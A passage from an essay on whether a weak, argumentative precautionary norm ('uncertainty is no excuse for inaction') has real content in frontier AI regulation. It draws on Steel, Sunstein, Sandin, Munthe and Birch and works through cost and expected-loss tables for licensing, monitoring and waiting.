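Anthropic's decision in November rested on weaker evidence. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI development, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. On 10 November, in an amended filing for a public share offering, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Five days earlier, METR had published its assessment, which estimated that progress at the company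 had roughly doubled in speed.

The norm would have prevented Anthropic from denying that it had met the threshold merely because nobody had conclusively shown the acceleration. It would not have made a forecast sufficient, but a stronger rule that the company had already written into its policy did. That rule has a clear advantage when progress is speeding up, because every month spent confirming the acceleration leaves less time to respond to it.

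Outsiders cannot easily check such a forecast, and Narayanan and Kapoor would object to basing public policy on one. But a company that binds only itself does not have to meet their standard for restricting other people. The forecast's credibility also depends on the company's interests. Announcing that it had met a safety threshold could bring Anthropic extra duties and attention from regulators, which makes the announcement more credible. However, prospective investors might also read it as a sign of technical leadership. A forecast that the threshold was still far away would deserve more suspicion, because the company would be excusing itself from its own safeguards.

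## If the norm selects no policy, is it empty?

California, New York and the EU could all have adopted their testing and reporting duties under the argumentative norm, but a government that preferred to wait could have obeyed it too. Sandin and colleagues thought such a norm achieves very little. They wrote that philosophers generally regard arguments from ignorance as trivially fallacious, so barring them "does not seem very demanding". They concluded that argumentative versions of the precautionary principle have limited philosophical interest, and spent the rest of their paper defending prescriptive ones. A critic could see the European chemical industry's move to an argumentative version as a sign that such a version places no burden on industry.

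The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar complaint in "The Paralyzing Principle" (*Regulation*, 2002). He described a continuum of precautionary principles, at one end of which are weak versions "to which no reasonable person could object".

### Would any reasonable person object?

Some reasonable people do object, including Narayanan and Kapoor, who would not let a government restrict people based on a disputed forecast, and anyone who thinks businesses should be free until somebody proves harm.

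Sandin and colleagues, replying to critics who called the precautionary principle a mere value judgement, argue that refusing to act without full scientific proof is also a value judgement, because it treats the evidence needed for action as equal to the evidence needed for science. Scientists set their standard of proof largely to avoid wasting research effort, and Sandin and colleagues add that it would be a strange coincidence if the same standard always suited practical decisions. But if "proof first" is a moral position and not just a mistake in logic, then a norm that forbids it is a position in a moral dispute, and is less trivial than Sandin and colleagues made out.

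A rule can also matter when everybody accepts it in general. Hardly anyone defends throwing away inconvenient data, but journals still need rules against it because researchers are tempted to do it. Casado's view that the US should change its rules only once it understands the marginal risks of AI suggests a similar temptation in AI policy.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel reports a sharper complaint from critics such as Sunstein. They say that a government should obviously take a precaution that is sure to prevent a catastrophe at almost no cost, but that a rule recommending this is no help because real decisions usually involve hard trade-offs. They were criticizing Gardiner's restricted maximin rule, but Rio seems open to the same complaint because it protects only cost-effective measures. However, a cost-effective measure can still be very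 expensive. A licensing law that costs $30 billion and has a 40% chance of preventing $100 billion of harm is worth more than it costs, but few people would find that decision easy.

### The paralysis objection

Sunstein makes a different objection. In *Precautions & nature* he argues that the precautionary principle is incoherent in its strongest forms. Suppose a principle forbids any option that might lead to a catastrophe. If a government lets a company release a powerful AI model, criminals might use it to attack hospitals and power grids. If the government refuses, people who repair software can't use the model, and a flaw they would have found with it might allow an equally bad attack. A licence that delays the release carries some of each risk. The principle forbids all three options, but the government has to choose one of them.

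In symbols, let A be the set of options, and let C(a) mean that option a might lead to a catastrophe. The strong principle permits only

{a ∈ A : not C(a)},

and this set is empty if C(a) is true of every option. The argumentative norm never removes anything from A. It removes some of the arguments people might give for an option, and an official can always choose the same option for another reason.

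Steel uses the term "dilemma objection" for the combined complaint that weak versions of the principle are trivial and strong ones are irrational. Most defenders have tried to rescue the strong versions. Sandin and colleagues addressed the charge that the principle would prohibit nearly everything, which Sweden's national association of fishermen had made about fishing. They replied that no authoritative version demands precaution without any evidence, and that a regulator can ignore dangers below some minimum probability. They also blamed narrow framing, since an official who bans a pesticide without considering famine will decide badly under any decision rule.

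Steel finds neither reply sufficient. Requiring a minimum level of evidence doesn't help when the evidence for the precaution's own dangers also meets it. In the AI case, there is good evidence both that attackers use the models and that defenders use them to find flaws. The contradiction also doesn't come only from narrow framing, because it can appear even when an official considers all the effects at once.

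### Harris and Holm against Sandin

The bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm had also argued that the principle was incoherent, in a 2002 paper on extending the human lifespan. Sandin replied in *A Paradox Out of Context* (2006), arguing, according to Steel, that precaution makes sense only relative to a particular danger. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is taking a precaution against infection, not against resistant bacteria, so the principle does not require her both to prescribe the drug and to withhold it.

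In *Reply to Sandin*, Holm denied that context removes the paradox. The version of the principle that he and Harris had attacked already named both the threat, which was serious, irreversible and irremediable harm to health or the environment, and the precautions, such as a moratorium. He then described a regress in the history of genetically modified plants. Before anyone made the first one, people had identified important risks by extrapolation and speculation, which may have been reasonable when so little was known. Those risks could have stopped the first experiment, and new risks could have stopped every later one, so nobody would have obtained the evidence that might have settled the matter.

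The regress is a real risk for a strict rule on AI. A developer usually has to train a model to find out what it can do. If the rule forbids training as long as the model might be dangerous, it also prevents the tests that could show the model is harmless.

Steel agrees with Holm about context. Doctors deciding on the best practice for antibiotics should consider resistance, and a principle that leaves it out encourages the tendency to fixate on one threat at a time.

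The argumentative norm avoids both the paradox and the regress because it forbids no treatment and no experiment. Holm nevertheless called it incoherent too. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration protects only cost-effective measures, and he asked how anyone could know that a measure is cost-effective when the science is so uncertain. But if nobody can know this, the norm never applies, so Holm's objection is better understood as another charge of emptiness than as a charge of incoherence.

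The objection is good in some cases. A reporting law might cost $10 million and prevent $1 billion of harm if the danger is real. Such a law is worth its cost when the probability of danger is above 1%, so an official needs to know only whether the probability is above or below 1%. The law is worth its cost at estimates as different as 3% and 40%. But the forecasting tournament's median estimates of extinction risk, 3% and 0.38%, fall on opposite sides of 1%. An official who finds both credible cannot say whether the law is worth its cost, and the norm then gives her no guidance. She also has to trust the figure for the harm prevented, which is hard to estimate for models with open-ended uses.

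### When the law might do harm too

The two-sided reading also bars lack of proof of safety as the only reason for restriction. So when both regulation and inaction may do harm, neither opponents nor supporters of a licensing law can win just by pointing out that nobody has proved the models dangerous or safe. Both sides have to address how likely and how bad the harms are, including harm the law itself might do, for example by slowing software repairs.

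An official who knew nothing about either harm would still know that the law costs money. That is an admissible reason for delay, and she would have no admissible reason to pass the law, so the two-sided reading would lead her to wait. Regulators rarely know so little about AI, but the less they know, the more the two-sided reading favours delay.

Another way for a one-sided norm to take account of the harm from regulation is to apply it to precautions too, as Sandin and colleagues recommend for the precautionary principle. Doing this with a strong principle produces the paradox, but with the argumentative norm it only gives officials more to consider. If a law might do serious harm by entrenching bad rules, officials must not use the lack of certainty about that harm as a reason to postpone a cost-effective remedy, such as an expiry date or California's yearly review of which models and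 developers its law covers. An official can obey the norm on both threats without contradiction, because it does not require her to eliminate either.

### Steel's meta-principle

Steel tries to escape the dilemma by giving the weak version a substantive role. According to his Meta-Precautionary Principle, officials who face a serious threat to the environment should not treat uncertainty as a reason to do nothing. He calls it "meta" because it restricts the rules officials use to choose a policy. They should avoid decision rules that are "susceptible to paralysis by scientific uncertainty", but the principle doesn't determine, for instance, whether they should allow 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion of arsenic in drinking water.

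A water authority might keep the limit at 50 until toxicologists have a well-founded probability of cancer for each lower level. The research could take decades, and people would drink the water in the meantime. Steel's principle rules out that procedure. The authority could still end up with a limit of 50, but only by a method that can reach an answer with the evidence available.

Munthe (2015), in *Precaution, bioethics and normative justification*, accepts that this answers the charge of triviality, because the principle conflicts with serious proposals for how society should manage risk. It plainly conflicts with one such proposal, which requires officials to show, before taking any precaution, that its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. Expected benefits depend on probabilities, so no precaution could meet this requirement where nobody has well-founded probabilities.

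According to Boyer's (2019) *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel treats a question as uncertain if scientists have no model whose predictions about it are empirically well confirmed. By this definition, the risk of losing control of AI is still uncertain, even though forecasters have assigned probabilities to it.

### From the meta-principle to a policy

To reach a policy, Steel adds what lawyers call the "tripod", a template that officials complete by stating how much knowledge of a threat is enough, how bad the harm has to be, and which precaution follows. Each way of completing it gives a different version of the precautionary principle. Under one version that Steel favours, according to Boyer, governments would phase out or significantly restrict any activity that could lead to a catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism.

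Steel also requires proportionality, which he divides into consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the version of the precautionary principle that justifies it doesn't also recommend against it. Efficiency means preferring less costly precautions among those that are consistent.

A licensing law for frontier AI illustrates the consistency test. AI models could plausibly cause a catastrophe by helping someone build biological weapons, so the version of the principle above supports restricting them. But opponents may describe a way the law itself could lead to catastrophe, perhaps by keeping a model from scientists during a pandemic. If that is also plausible, the same version recommends restricting the law and so cannot justify it. A law that exempts vetted scientists might pass the test. The original law might also pass if officials used a version that required experimental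 evidence of the threat and opponents could offer only a hypothetical mechanism.

Efficiency can be tried on the options from the original loss table, with the simple registration scheme added:

| Option | Cost | Harm left if the risk is real |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 30 | 10 |
| Monitoring | 5 | 55 |
| Registration only | 1 | 96 |

If the aim is to reduce the harm to 20 or less, licensing is the only option that qualifies. If 60 is tolerable, monitoring also qualifies, and it is the efficient choice because it is cheaper. If any reduction will do, registration is the efficient choice, even though it prevents almost none of the harm.

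Steel's method therefore selects a policy, and in these examples it needs no probabilities. He also applies the meta-principle to efficiency, so officials are not allowed to keep delaying while experts argue over which of two precautions is cheaper. But the method selects a policy only after someone has decided what level of evidence to require and how much harm to tolerate.

By that stage the norm is no longer purely argumentative. Munthe describes the whole theory as a procedural requirement, a decision rule and a standard for scientific evidence at once. The meta-principle is the part that resembles Rio, while the completed tripod selects the policy. A government could accept the meta-principle and still reject every version of the tripod that Steel recommends.

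### What the reviewers objected to

Munthe admires the book but thinks proportionality "provides scant guidance" on which version to use. Officials can set the levels of knowledge and harm in countless ways, and the resulting precautions may all be proportionate yet burden society to radically different degrees. The licensing example supports his point, because changing the required evidence reversed the result.

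Munthe also disputes Steel's view that consistency eliminates versions that ban everything. He argues that consistency tests only whether a version can justify a particular precaution. A version that recommends against every precaution is useless in practice, but that doesn't make it wrong, just as the absence of unicorns doesn't refute a rule against torturing them. He would add a separate requirement that an acceptable version must not systematically ban all the options.

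Munthe's deeper objection concerns why anyone should take precautions at all. Steel argues from history that governments have often responded to environmental problems too late, with severe consequences, and have seldom rushed into rules that did serious damage, so policy needs a correction toward precaution. Munthe answers that people need a moral theory before they can call those delays errors and decide how much correction is due. Because Steel avoids ethical theory, Munthe considers Steel's own theory unsupported.

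Boyer points out that the history of late regulation covers less than Steel's principle does. That history concerns public policy on catastrophic threats to health and the environment that have a plausible mechanism, whereas Steel is willing to apply the principle to preemptive war and to riding a motorcycle without a helmet. Boyer thinks other fields, such as economics, might have similar histories. For AI, somebody would have to show that governments also tend to regulate new digital technologies too late, and late regulation of asbestos is only weak evidence of that. Boyer also warns that the principle is not a "ready-to-use decision rule", because officials still need discussion and value judgements to apply it.

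The objection about history matters less to someone who wants only the argumentative norm, because a rule that imposes no precaution needs less justification than one that does. But the main defence of a one-sided norm was that regulators are biased towards ignoring early warnings, and the evidence for that bias comes largely from the same environmental record.

### Crabs, lobsters and missing detail

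The philosopher Colin Klein raised another difficulty in a debate about animal welfare. Following Steel, he regards the precautionary principle as a meta-norm, and he expects laws derived from it to lack "the fineness of grain that we would hope to achieve".

He was commenting on a proposal by Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, for deciding which animals the law should protect. *Refining the precautionary framework* (Birch 2017) shows how much somebody has to add to the norm before it selects a policy. Birch's rule requires a statistically significant experimental result showing at least one credible sign of sentience in at least one species. That is enough to protect the species' entire order, so a result in crabs would also protect lobsters and shrimps. He admits that the order is a coarse category but prefers to err on the side of caution.

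None of these details follows from the norm that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. Someone could accept the norm and ask for two signs of sentience instead of one, as some of Birch's commentators did. Nor does the norm settle the details of frontier AI laws, such as California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, New York's deadline of 72 hours, or the choice between a threshold based on computing power and one based on test results.

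Birch's case also shows why people might want such a norm even though it lacks detail. In 2005 a European scientific panel recommended extending animal protection to crabs and their relatives, but the EU did not adopt the recommendation. Researchers later repeated the experiments behind it on a related species and did not get the same results. Newer experiments found other signs of sentience, but by 2017 neither the EU nor Britain had responded. Birch complained that governments were using tentative evidence as an excuse to kick the issue "into the long grass", when the evidence will always be tentative. For disputed cases he proposed urgent research and an early review, with a presumption of protection if nothing new turned up.

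*Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) tries to make a rule about arguments more practical by specifying what a good appeal to precaution looks like. Through public debate, each society would agree on a pattern of argument and critical questions for testing it. People would ask how plausible it is that an activity will cause the damage, and how far the activity's value makes up for it. Officials who accepted the premises would have to carry out the conclusion. This gives the rule practical force, but only by making it prescriptive again, and society still has to answer the questions that the argumentative norm left open.

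### Three kinds of content

A norm has content if it selects an option, rules out a way of making decisions, or changes which justifications an official may give. Critics who call this norm empty are right that it doesn't select an option. Regulators who used maximin chose licensing, those who used minimax regret chose monitoring, and those who used expected loss chose to wait, yet all of them obeyed the norm.

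It is wrong about procedures. Consider an official who refuses to act on any AI risk until somebody has a well-founded probability for it. Suppose that waiting would lose 1,000 if the risk is real, the larger figure considered earlier, and that credible estimates of the probability run from 1% to 20%. The expected losses are:

| Probability | Licensing | Monitoring | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30.1 | 5.55 | 10 |
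| 20% | 32 | 16 | 200 |

Monitoring has the lowest expected loss across the whole range. The experts' disagreement therefore doesn't affect the choice, but the official still waits because no single estimate is well founded. She would also wait if the possible loss were a million. Steel's principle excludes her procedure outright. The argumentative norm excludes it less directly, because giving her real reason for the delay would break the norm.

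Steel's principle excludes the procedure, but an official can still decide to wait. If waiting loses only 100 when the risk is real, an official who uses rough probability estimates will wait when all of them are below 1/9. The principle also doesn't exclude the opposite procedure, in which a regulator blocks every model until its developer has a well-founded probability of harm. That procedure stalls innovation rather than precaution, so only a two-sided version of the principle would exclude both procedures.

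The norm most directly changes how officials justify their decisions, which can affect later decisions even when it doesn't affect the present one. An official who rejects a reporting law because nobody has proved the danger can give the same reason every year until somebody does. An objection based on compliance costs may weaken if those costs fall. For example, if another state copied California's requirements, developers could reuse the same documents, so the extra cost would be much lower than in California. An official there who had objected to the cost would need to reconsider, even if nobody had yet proved the danger.

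### Restating doubt as a claim about cost

Because the norm covers only the reasons people give, an official who thinks the danger is imaginary can evade it by saying that the law is too expensive. But other people can check a claim about cost, whereas "nobody has proved the danger" contains no figure to check. Suppose the official says that a reporting law would cost developers $50 million. The law would prevent $500 million of harm if the danger is real, and she puts the probability of that at 3%, so the expected benefit is $15 million and she rejects the law. An auditor then finds that the law covers ten companies, each of which would spend 2,000 hours on the reports at $150 an hour. The total is $3 million, so the law is worth passing on her own estimate of the danger.

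Evasion still does some damage. If officials hide their real reason for a decision, their opponents spend months refuting an argument the officials never cared about, and the public gets a less honest account. If an official said plainly that she does not believe in the danger, people could at least show her the evidence for it.

The norm would also change what companies have an incentive to fund. An industry that can stop a law by casting doubt on the science will pay for doubt, as tobacco companies did. If doubt no longer stops laws, the industry will pay for alarming estimates of cost instead. An official who wants to avoid scrutiny is much safer citing estimates of lost innovation than estimates of paperwork costs, because auditors can compare paperwork estimates with what companies later spend, but nobody can count the products that companies would have made.
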